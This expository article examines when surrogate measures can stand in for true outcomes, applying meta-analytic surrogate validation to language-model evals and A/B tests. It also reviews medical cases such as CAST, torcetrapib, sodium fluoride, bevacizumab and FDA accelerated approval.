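Companies that build products on language models face the same prediction problem when they change a prompt or swap models. They can run a quick offline test, often scored by another language model, or an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and measures what they do. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the meta-analytic approach to this choice, treating each product change as a trial, the offline score as S and the users' behaviour as T.

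Schultzberg proves that the Prentice criterion and trial-level validity are independent, using two constructions. In the first, every product change raises S by either 1 or 2, and T depends on S alone. The strength of that dependence varies between changes so that the effect on T is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the effect on S. The Prentice criterion holds within each change, but the effect on S does not help predict even the direction of the effect on T. In the second, every change shifts S and T by the same amount, but S and T each have their own random noise. The effect on S therefore predicts the effect on T perfectly across trials. The criterion still fails because S measures the treatment's effect with noise, so Z carries information about T that S does not.

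The first construction is less worrying for answer correctness than it sounds, because it requires a surrogate that goes with a worse true endpoint in half of the comparisons, and right answers are unlikely to have worse reasoning than wrong ones. Under the Prentice criterion, soundness would therefore rise with accuracy, though by an amount that may be hard to predict. The second construction is closer to what developers hope for. If training improves reasoning and nothing else, the criterion fails, as the previous section found, but accuracy changes in proportion to soundness. The trial-level R-squared is therefore 1, and a developer who relied on the Prentice criterion would reject a perfect trial-level surrogate.

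#### Noise in the measured effects

An analyst never sees the true effects, only estimates from finite samples. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, they blur the relationship. Schultzberg shows that the observed R-squared settles at

$$\frac{V_S}{V_S + N_S} \times \frac{V_T}{V_T + N_T} \times R^2_{\text{trial}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true effects across changes and $N$ is the variance of the measurement error. In an example about a customer-support agent, the offline test has $V_S = 4$ and $N_S = 1$, while the A/B test has as much noise as signal. A true R-squared of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team could easily discard a useful surrogate on the strength of that figure.

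The correction is to subtract the known error variances before computing the R-squared. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected one was too high by 0.03. But the correction needs a lot of data. If the team in the five-change example had graded 174 solutions from each model, the number for which Yeadon and colleagues got human labels, and about half were sound, the standard error of each soundness change would be more than 5 points and its variance about 29. The five observed changes have a variance of only 7.3, so subtracting the noise would give a negative variance. To get the standard error down to one point, the team would have to grade about 5,000 solutions from each model.

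Noise can also make a surrogate look too good, which is the greater danger when S and T come from the same solutions. If one batch happens to contain unusually easy problems, the model's accuracy and soundness will both look better than they are. Schultzberg simulated such correlated errors with a true R-squared of 0.60. The method estimated it as 0.86 when the correlation between the errors was 0.3, and as 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5. A developer can reduce this bias by measuring accuracy on one set of problems and soundness on another, because the trial-level approach needs only the two average effects.

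#### What an R-squared is worth

Schultzberg uses the estimates to decide when to release a change without an A/B test. The team releases the change if the offline gain is large enough that the probability of no benefit to users is at most 10%. It rejects the change if the probability of a benefit is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise. The release threshold is a surrogate threshold effect with a looser standard than the 95% interval above. Assuming the team knows the relationship exactly and effects are normally distributed, the rule for the support agent is as follows.

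| Trial-level R-squared | Offline gain needed for release (points) | Released without a test | Rejected without a test | Still need an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R-squared of 0.9, higher than in the successful breast cancer example, the team would have to test more than half of the changes directly. Most changes have small effects, and only a very close relationship can distinguish a small benefit from a small harm. Under the rule, the team also stops getting evidence about the changes it no longer tests, so Schultzberg recommends random audits.

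The past changes also have to be comparable with the next one. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change. The offline test has no predictive value within either kind, but one kind has larger average effects on both S and T, so pooling them gives an R-squared of 0.81. Comparing a small language model with a much larger one carries the same risk. The larger model may well have both higher accuracy and better reasoning, but this would not show that a change of recipe that raises one will raise the other.

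#### A judge that treats two versions differently

Mistakes in judging the outputs are another source of error, and more data does not reduce it. Suppose a language model judges whether each output is good, and correctly labels 90% of the good outputs and 95% of the bad ones. If it is equally accurate on the old and new versions, every measured effect is 85% of its true size (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), so a true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. This does not lower the R-squared, because it rescales every effect by the same factor.

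Suppose the judge recognises only 87% of the good outputs from the new version, perhaps because their style is less familiar. If 65% of the new outputs are good, the judge misses an extra 3% of them, which lowers the score by 1.95 points. The reported effect is 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Schultzberg notes that a larger sample would only make the wrong result more precise. If the team knew only that the judge's accuracy differed by at most three points between versions, the true effect could lie anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2. People would have to label outputs from both versions to narrow this range.

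For mathematics problems with an answer key, the program that checks the answers usually has no such bias. The risk is in measuring soundness, because a team that can't afford human graders may use a model as the judge. If a new training recipe makes false steps look more convincing, the judge will accept more of them, and the estimated effect on soundness will be too favourable. In the 1,000-problem example, if the judge caught only 85% of the new recipe's unsound solutions but otherwise had the accuracy above, the estimate would show a gain of about 2 points instead of the true loss of 4.

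#### Headlines on Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, an American media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it described what readers would get. The true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked.

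Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise would have reduced the R-squared by only about a third, and the corrected value was still just 0.023. The release threshold was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test. This is reassuring about the rule, because it released nothing on weak evidence. It is not much evidence about model judges in general, because Schultzberg scored the headlines for clarity, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. The pooled figure also covers ten kinds of headline change, with too few examples of each to analyse separately.

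### The surrogate paradox

When the trial-level relationship is weak, gains in S are uninformative, and they can also be misleading. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves S and a better S improves T, yet the treatment makes T worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy the Prentice criterion, principal surrogacy or Lauritzen's requirement that the treatment work only through S.

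*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* repeats their numerical example, which has two groups of patients.

| | 70% of patients | 30% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a good S, without → with the drug | 2% → 99% | 98% → 79% |
| Share with a good T, if S is bad | 98% | 0% |
| Share with a good T, if S is good | 99% | 98% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a good S by 62 percentage points. A good S raises the chance of a good T by 30 points on average. But the drug improves S mainly in patients who would do well anyway and worsens it in patients whose T depends on S, so the overall share with a good T falls by 4.9 points.

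For language models, where S can't cause T, the matching case is one where accuracy rises and right answers have better reasoning than wrong ones, but soundness still falls, as in the 1,000-problem example.

In 2013, the biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise, and MacCormick and colleagues present them as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate.

#### Does the treatment harm T by some other path?

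A drug may improve S and also have a toxic side effect unrelated to S. The equivalent in model training is a model that learns to recall answers and so no longer needs its written steps to reach them. Training on answers alone does nothing to stop those steps from getting worse. Accuracy rises because of the recall, while the reasoning in the steps becomes less sound.

An investigator might be able to argue from biology that a drug has no such side path in patients. A developer can't make that argument about training a language model, because any effect of training on the reasoning has to bypass the answer. The developer can only find out whether that effect is good or bad. A sharp drop in accuracy when the numbers in a problem are changed would suggest that the model is recalling answers, but a model whose accuracy holds up might still write unsound steps.

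#### Do S and T go together only because of something else?

Healthier patients tend to have both better test results and longer lives, even if the test result has no influence on survival. For language models, the obvious common cause is how easy the problem is. Suppose a model attempts 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones. On the easy ones it gets 90% of the answers right and reasons soundly 90% of the time, and on the hard ones both figures are 30%. Suppose also that, within each set, right answers are no more likely to have sound reasoning than wrong ones. Over all 1,000 problems, 75% of right answers have sound reasoning, compared with 37.5% of wrong answers, only because most right answers come from easy problems and most wrong answers come from hard ones.

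If a new recipe then doubles accuracy on the hard problems to 60% through better guessing, but soundness on them falls to 20%, overall accuracy rises from 60% to 75% while overall soundness falls from 60% to 55%.

This is an extreme case, since a sound argument normally does lead to the right answer. In practice, the ease of a problem can inflate the correlation but can't explain all of it. A developer can easily check this for a model by sampling many solutions to the same problem and seeing whether those with correct answers are more often sound than those with wrong ones. This comparison is also the one that matters for training with group-based rewards like those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which scores each solution relative to others for the same problem. If the correlation came entirely from differences between problems, such training would not favour sound reasoning.

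#### Does the treatment improve S in the wrong cases?

In Chen and colleagues' numerical example, the drug affects T only through S, but the patients whose S it improves aren't the patients whose T depends on S.

A training recipe could likewise gain accuracy on problems that can be answered correctly without sound steps. Suppose that, of 1,000 problems, 700 are easy to guess, perhaps because they have only a few options, and 300 can only be solved by a sound argument. On the first set, the new recipe raises right answers from 350 to 500 but leaves sound solutions at 300. On the second set, right answers and sound solutions both fall from 200 to 170. Overall, accuracy rises from 55% to 67%, and soundness falls from 50% to 47%.

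This version of the paradox is the easiest to detect because nobody has to read the reasoning. Accuracy itself has fallen on the 300 problems that require an argument, and the team will see this if it reports accuracy separately for each kind of problem. To do that, it needs to know in advance which problems are easy to guess.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

If the answer to all three of VanderWeele's questions is "probably not", the surrogate is unlikely to mislead. MacCormick and colleagues describe this as a subjective judgement that rests on background knowledge. For answer correctness, that knowledge isn't encouraging, since models learn shortcuts and some problems are easier to guess than others.

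Statisticians have also found conditions that depend only on data. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) presents one set, by Wu and colleagues. Translated to this setting, the first condition is that right answers have sound reasoning at least as often as wrong ones under one of the recipes. The second is that reasoning is sound at least as often under the new recipe as under the old one, both among right answers and among wrong ones. If accuracy rises and these conditions hold, soundness cannot fall. The 1,000-problem example violates the second condition among right answers.

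A developer can check these conditions by grading solutions from both recipes, but after grading a representative sample from the new recipe, the developer already knows whether soundness rose or fell and doesn't need a surrogate. It is more useful to track the conditions across past recipes, to see whether the share of right answers that have sound reasoning tends to hold steady.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* gives a test for the paradox that needs no outcome data for the new treatment. It uses S and T from patients on the old treatment, S alone from patients on the new one, and an outside estimate of how much S affects T. If the effect of S on T exceeds a threshold that depends on the other data, the paradox is impossible. Below the threshold, some process that produces the paradox would fit the data equally well, so no better test is possible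 with the same information.

The threshold is very demanding. In an application to intensive blood-pressure treatment, normal blood pressure would have had to raise the ten-year survival rate by more than 68.8 percentage points, but the estimated increase was 1.35 points. Without the assumption that treatment works only through blood pressure, the requirement rose to 92.7 points, which the paper calls impossible to reach for a disease that is not a pandemic.

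The method doesn't carry over directly to models, because it needs an effect of S on T. Accuracy by itself can establish little. If a solution with a wrong answer never counts as fully sound, soundness can't exceed accuracy. Reasoning has therefore certainly got worse if the new recipe's accuracy is below the old recipe's soundness. But no accuracy figure guarantees that reasoning has improved, because a model could in principle get every answer right with unsound reasoning every time.

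Some criteria cannot be checked even with unlimited trials. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) explains that no set of randomised trials can show how a treatment's effect on S relates to its effect on T within the same person. This limit does not apply to models, because a developer can run both checkpoints on the same problem.

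That leaves the trial-level approach, which gives a probability of the paradox but can't exclude it. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report that VanderWeele considered it the most effective way to assess the risk. They describe measures by Elliott and colleagues that use the joint distribution of the two effects to calculate how often a new treatment would improve S but worsen T. The risk depends on the average size of the effects as well as their correlation. It can be low despite a weak correlation if treatments nearly always improve both endpoints by a wide margin, and high despite a strong one if the average benefit is close to zero. For the five training changes, a normal distribution with the observed means, variances and covariance gives a risk of about 16%. This calculation treats estimates from five points as exact and assumes that the next change resembles the previous ones, an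 assumption nobody can verify beforehand for a truly new kind of training.

A treatment that helps on average can also harm some patients. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's S, a better S never worsens anyone's T, and the treatment improves T by 3 percentage points on average. The Prentice criterion also holds, yet the treatment worsens T for 23.5% of the patients. They show that this can't happen with a binary surrogate that carries the treatment's whole effect, but a final answer is not such a surrogate. A recipe could therefore raise soundness overall and still damage the reasoning on some kinds of problem. A team that cares about those problems has to grade them separately.

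## What happened to patients when drugs were judged by surrogates

The surrogate paradox has occurred in medicine, as have milder failures of surrogates. In each case below, researchers discovered the failure only through a randomised trial that counted patient outcomes such as deaths, fractures or infections. The cases fall into four groups based on why the surrogate failed, although for some drugs the cause is still disputed.

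### Harm by another route

#### Encainide and flecainide

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats from the heart's lower chambers. Those with many are more likely to die than those with few, even when their hearts pump equally well. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent some of these deaths, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them very effectively.

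The FDA had approved both drugs only for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Many doctors also prescribed them to patients who had extra beats but no symptoms. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989. The CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledges that nobody knew then whether the treatment saved lives.

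Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) set out to answer this. They first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it removed most of the extra beats. Only patients who responded were then randomised to receive either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved in everyone later assigned to a drug.

According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died within an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Rhythm disorders killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Deaths from all other causes were about equal, at 3 and 5.

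The investigators said the mechanism was unknown, but the data suggest a possible one. About the same number of patients in each group had a sudden death or a sign that the heart was short of blood, such as chest pain or another heart attack (131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo). But 55 of these events were fatal on the drugs, compared with 17 on placebo. Both drugs slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat. This may do little harm in healthy muscle but turn a survivable shortage of blood into a fatal rhythm disorder.

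A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. Over the longer term, 49 patients on the drug and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of a rhythm disorder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three drugs had suppressed the extra beats without saving lives, which suggests that the beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart and not the cause of the deaths. If so, removing them would have brought little benefit to offset the harm.

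#### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, which high-density lipoprotein particles carry in the blood. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks. The drug blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of those particles. *Obicetrapib*, a review of a later drug of the same kind, traces the idea of blocking CETP to a discovery in 1990 that people with an inherited lack of the protein had very high HDL, together with evidence that they had less heart disease. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL cholesterol, which low-density lipoprotein particles carry and which contributes to blocked arteries, so the drug improved two trusted markers.

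No regulator approved torcetrapib, because its maker, Pfizer, tested it against patient outcomes first. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 7,533 people at high risk of heart disease took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and 7,534 took atorvastatin alone. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported that after a year, HDL rose by 72.1% and LDL fell by 24.9% in the torcetrapib group. But 6.2% of that group had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 5.0% of the others, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). The death rate was also 58% higher in the torcetrapib group than in the group taking atorvastatin alone.

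The trial was supposed to last 4.5 years on average. On 1 December 2006, after about a year and a half, a routine safety review found 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it, and Pfizer ended the drug's development at once (Pink Sheet, 2006).

The most likely cause is a side effect unrelated to cholesterol. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* points out that the same effects occur in animals that lack CETP, the protein the drug blocks, and that other CETP inhibitors don't cause them.

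Blood pressure can't be the whole explanation, however. The American College of Cardiology notes that 0.9% of patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died, compared with 1.5% of the rest. Nine patients on torcetrapib died of infections and 24 of cancer, compared with none and 14 in the other group. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

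Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, measured 986 proteins in stored blood samples from ILLUMINATE. After three months, 200 had changed in the torcetrapib group, compared with 18 in the comparison group. Many of the 200 are involved in inflammation and immunity, which might help explain the infections. A risk score based on nine proteins, which researchers had developed earlier on other patients, rose by about one percentage point relative to the comparison group. The harm was therefore detectable at three months, while the cholesterol results looked excellent. The analysis was retrospective, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the protein test, so it needs repeating with another drug.

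### A broken link between measure and outcome

#### Raising HDL without the side effects

The torcetrapib results did not show whether raising HDL would help patients if the drug were otherwise harmless. Trials of three more CETP inhibitors answered this question. In the table below, the cholesterol changes for evacetrapib and anacetrapib come from earlier, smaller trials. A ratio above 1 means more cardiovascular events with the drug.

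| Drug | Patients in outcome trial | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Ratio of event rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31% to +40% | almost none | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +95% | −22% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +138% | −23% | 0.91 |

Dalcetrapib is the most informative case because it raised HDL and did almost nothing else. Patients took it for a median of 31 months with no benefit, and those whose HDL changed most did no better than the rest. Genetic studies had similar results. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that people whose genes raise only HDL have no less heart disease, while people with less active CETP benefit in proportion to how much lower their LDL is. High HDL seems to accompany good heart health without causing much of it.

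The evacetrapib trial is harder to interpret. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, found events in 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% of those on placebo. But they stopped the trial after a median of 26 months, which may have been too soon for the lower LDL to show an effect. The anacetrapib trial lasted about four years and showed a benefit.

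The drop in LDL can account for that benefit without any effect from HDL. Anacetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.3 mmol/L, as measured by the most accurate method. In statin trials, each reduction of 1 mmol/L cuts cardiovascular events by about 22%, so a reduction of 0.3 mmol/L should cut them by about 7%, close to the 9% found in the anacetrapib trial.

Torcetrapib probably belongs in both groups, with a harmful side effect and a main surrogate whose improvement brought little benefit. *High-Density Lipoprotein* doubts that side effects explain the drug's failure. It argues that the improvements in HDL and LDL should have nearly eliminated the deaths, so a side effect would have had to increase mortality by about 125% to explain the result. But three quarters of that expected improvement came from HDL. By the same arithmetic as before, if HDL has no influence and only the fall in LDL counts,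 the expected reduction in cardiovascular events is about 13%, and a side effect that raised them by 44% would be enough.

#### Sodium fluoride

Osteoporosis makes bones thin and fragile. People with denser bones have fewer fractures, and sodium fluoride makes the body build bone, especially in the spine. Uncontrolled studies had also suggested that fluoride reduced spinal fractures, as Kleerekoper explains in the report of a trial with 84 women. Doctors in several countries prescribed fluoride for osteoporosis, although the FDA never approved it for this use.

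The best-known trial gave 101 women with osteoporosis 75 mg of fluoride a day and another 101 a placebo. Both groups also received extra calcium. Over four years, bone density in the lower spine increased by 35% with fluoride. The women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that chance could explain. Outside the spine, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24. About a third of the women in each group dropped out, but dropouts alone seem unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

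Part of the problem was where the new bone grew. Fluoride thickened the spongy bone inside the spine and hip, but density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone that gets most of its strength from its hard outer layer. The new bone may also have been weaker than normal bone of the same density.

Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994), in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, examined how fractures varied with density in the same trial, with up to six years of data for some women. As spinal density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, spinal fractures fell to 24 per 100 women per year. At a density of 1.6, which women with osteoporosis are unlikely to reach without treatment, the rate was 52. Higher density still went with fewer fractures unless density had risen quickly or blood fluoride had risen a great deal. Fracture risk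 therefore differed between women with the same density, which violates the Prentice criterion.

The dose and preparation made a difference. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, pooled the available trials and found no overall reduction in spinal fractures, and more fractures elsewhere at higher doses. *Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports 70% to 80% fewer spinal fractures with a slow-release form that kept blood fluoride lower. Bone density increased by about 5% in each treatment cycle. If that result is right, patients benefited from a moderate increase in bone density, the surrogate, but not from a larger one.

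### An effect too small to matter

#### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. In breast cancer that had spread, the surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. It seemed a natural choice because a patient whose cancer is under control should live longer. The first trial showed a large effect on progression-free survival.

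That trial, E2100, assigned 368 patients to bevacizumab with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel and 354 to paclitaxel alone. *Paclitaxel plus bevacizumab versus paclitaxel alone for metastatic breast cancer* (Miller, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reported median progression-free survival of 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 without, and median overall survival of 26.7 and 25.2 months. Chance could easily explain the difference in overall survival, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Of the patients on bevacizumab, 14.8% had severe high blood pressure, compared with none of the others, and 1.9% had a stroke or a similar loss of blood supply to the brain.

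The FDA approved this use in February 2008 on the condition that the manufacturer, Genentech, submit results from two more trials. In one, AVADO, 736 patients received a different chemotherapy drug with either a placebo or one of two doses of bevacizumab. The higher dose delayed progression from 8.0 to 8.8 months, according to CancerNetwork's *Bevacizumab improves PFS advanced breast cancer*. In the other, RIBBON-1, which had 1,237 patients, the median delay was about three months with one kind of chemotherapy and about one month with others. Neither trial found that patients on bevacizumab lived longer.

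The FDA's *BLA 125085 Avastin (bevacizumab) Withdraw Memo* concluded that these trials had not confirmed the size of the original benefit. The agency withdrew the breast cancer indication, effective 18 November 2011, but bevacizumab remained on the market for other cancers. European regulators continued to allow its use with paclitaxel for breast cancer on much the same evidence. The disagreement is partly about values, since a delay in progression may be worth something to a patient even if she doesn't live longer.

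Bevacizumab improved the surrogate in all three trials. The improvement was too small or too brief to have a visible effect on survival, and it came with serious side effects. As in colorectal cancer, later treatments may also have made any difference in survival harder to detect.

#### Makena

Makena was the brand name of hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The surrogate was birth before 37 weeks, and the true endpoint was the baby's health. Doctors had good reason to trust this surrogate, because premature babies are much more likely to die or fall seriously ill.

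In a trial published in 2003, 36.3% of the 310 women who received the hormone later sold as Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of the 153 who received a placebo. The FDA approved Makena on this basis in February 2011 and required a larger confirmatory trial. That trial, PROLONG, assigned 1,130 women to the hormone and 578 to placebo. In the hormone group, 11.0% of women gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group. Death or serious illness occurred in 5.6% of newborns in the hormone group and 5.0% in the placebo group. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

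Makena differs from the other cases because the drug didn't improve the surrogate when researchers tested it again. In PROLONG, 23.1% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 21.9% on placebo. The case therefore shows that one trial can give a misleading result about a drug's effect on a surrogate, not that premature birth is a bad surrogate. The placebo group in the first trial had an unusually high rate of premature birth, which would have made the drug look better than it was. The women in PROLONG were at lower risk, and only about a quarter of them lived in the United States, so some doctors argued that the drug might still help women at higher risk. The FDA found no convincing evidence of this.

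### A benefit that the surrogate missed

A surrogate can also make an effective treatment look ineffective. Chronic granulomatous disease is a rare inherited disorder in which white blood cells can't produce enough superoxide, a chemical they use to kill bacteria and fungi, so patients get repeated, dangerous infections. Interferon gamma, a protein that activates immune cells, had raised superoxide production in cells from some patients, so its production was the obvious surrogate for a short trial.

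The investigators instead counted infections for up to a year. In their trial, published in 1991, 63 patients received interferon gamma and 65 received a placebo. Fourteen patients on interferon had serious infections, compared with 30 on placebo. With repeat infections included, the totals were 20 and 56. Superoxide production did not measurably change. If the investigators had measured only superoxide, they would have abandoned a drug that prevented more than half of the serious infections. The FDA approved interferon gamma for the disease in December 1990 because of its effect on infections.

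Researchers still don't know exactly how the drug works in these patients. It presumably strengthens some other defence against infection, so the surrogate correctly reflected the cause of the disease but not how the treatment helped.

Judging drugs by how well they suppressed extra heartbeats led to the same kind of error. Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs, improved survival after a heart attack in patients with rhythm disorders, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. Ranking heart drugs by that measure would have put encainide and flecainide, which increased deaths, above beta blockers.

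### Surrogates that held up

#### HIV viral load

The amount of HIV in a patient's blood, known as the viral load, has become one of the most trusted surrogates in medicine. The biological case for it was strong from the start because the virus causes the disease. But biology had also seemed to favour another surrogate for HIV treatment, the count of CD4 cells, which are immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, 877 people without symptoms took the drug zidovudine immediately and 872 waited until they became ill. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, but three-year survival was 92%, compared with 94% for delayed treatment.

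Viral load was accepted as a surrogate because of trials that measured both the virus and the patients' health. In one, published in 1997, researchers gave 1,156 patients two older drugs, either with or without the new drug indinavir. Adding indinavir suppressed the virus far more effectively, and 6% of the patients who received it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. The HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group (2000) then combined 16 randomised trials. Treatments that reduced viral load more tended to prevent more illness and death, but two treatments with similar effects on the virus could differ in their effects on patients. By then the FDA was granting full approval to HIV drugs that kept the virus suppressed for about a year.

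#### LDL cholesterol under statins

The FDA approved the first statin, lovastatin, in 1987 because it lowered LDL cholesterol. Strong evidence that statins save lives came seven years later, from a Scandinavian trial of another statin, simvastatin, in people with heart disease. Over about five years, 182 of 2,221 patients on simvastatin died, compared with 256 of 2,223 on placebo. Lower LDL had correctly predicted fewer deaths, but until the trial doctors had to rely on indirect evidence, much of it from older drugs such as cholestyramine.

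The evidence is now much stronger. A pooled analysis of 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants found that events fell in proportion to the drop in LDL, and is the source of the 22% per mmol/L figure. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* also compares people who inherited LDL-lowering variants of several genes. For the same reduction in LDL, risk fell by about the same amount whichever gene was responsible. Three of those genes correspond to statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors, and all three types of drug have prevented cardiovascular events in trials.

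Even this does not guarantee that a new drug that lowers LDL will help patients. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter without helping them. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* describes two large trials in which doctors added niacin, a vitamin that lowers LDL and raises HDL, to statin treatment. Neither trial found fewer deaths or less cardiovascular disease. Doctors can use a proven surrogate to estimate the benefit of the change in LDL, but not the drug's other effects.

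#### Bone density after fluoride

Bone density failed as a surrogate for fluoride's effects, but the FDA formally qualified it as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials on 19 December 2025, as the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes. The agency requires evidence of a trial-level association to qualify a surrogate. The project that assembled this evidence started in 2013 and took more than a decade, even though osteoporosis trials had already measured bone density and no new trials were needed.

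This finding is compatible with the fluoride result because a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. DeMets and colleagues warn that even another drug in the same class may have side effects that break the link between the surrogate and the outcome. Most modern osteoporosis drugs build or preserve bone of fairly normal quality. If a new drug produced dense but brittle bone, a trial that measured only density could still give a misleading result.

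### Accelerated approval and its record

The FDA distinguishes between two levels of evidence for a surrogate. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure for preventing stroke, can support full approval. For serious diseases, a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, which the agency created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. The manufacturer then has to complete a confirmatory trial after the drug goes on sale. If that trial fails, or the manufacturer never completes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

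Approving drugs based on surrogates gives patients promising drugs years earlier, but some of those drugs won't work. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the surrogate correctly predicts benefit and how quickly confirmatory trials reveal the mistakes.

#### How many cancer drugs showed a benefit

Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019) examined 93 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way up to 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of them (20%). Many of the other trials had measured a surrogate again, and some had not finished.

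Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, allowed more time for the trials to finish by looking at 46 uses that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, each with at least five years of follow-up.

| Status of the 46 approvals | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
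| Confirmatory trial still unfinished | 7 | 15% |
| Longer survival or better quality of life shown in a confirmatory trial | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Since only 20 uses had a demonstrated benefit and 29 received full approval, at least nine received it without evidence that patients lived longer or felt better. Liu and colleagues also examined the basis for all 48 conversions to full approval among drugs approved from 2013 to 2023. The basis was overall survival in 19 cases, progression-free survival in 21 and tumour shrinkage in seven. The remaining drug received full approval although its confirmatory trial had failed. So for more than half of these drugs, the FDA based full approval on a surrogate, either the one used for the initial approval or a different one.

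The remaining 57% of drugs may still work. A confirmatory trial that measures progression can't show a survival benefit if nobody follows the patients for long enough. Many cancer trials also let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their tumour grows, which reduces any difference in survival. The figures show that, after five years or more, doctors often still don't know whether a drug helps.

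Part of the reason is that the surrogates have weak support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 FDA validation studies of cancer surrogates, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival. The evidence is not much better for chronic diseases other than cancer. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for these diseases, 22 of which had no published meta-analysis comparing treatment effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Only three had consistently strong support.

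Official acceptance of a surrogate doesn't always match its scientific support. *From Survival to Significance*, Duke Clinical Research Institute's summary of an October 2025 expert meeting, contrasts progression-free survival with the rate at which kidney function declines. The kidney measure predicts kidney failure very well across treatments and populations, but the FDA has accepted it only in selected cases. Progression-free survival is widely used despite its weaker link to how long patients live.

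#### When the confirmatory trial comes late

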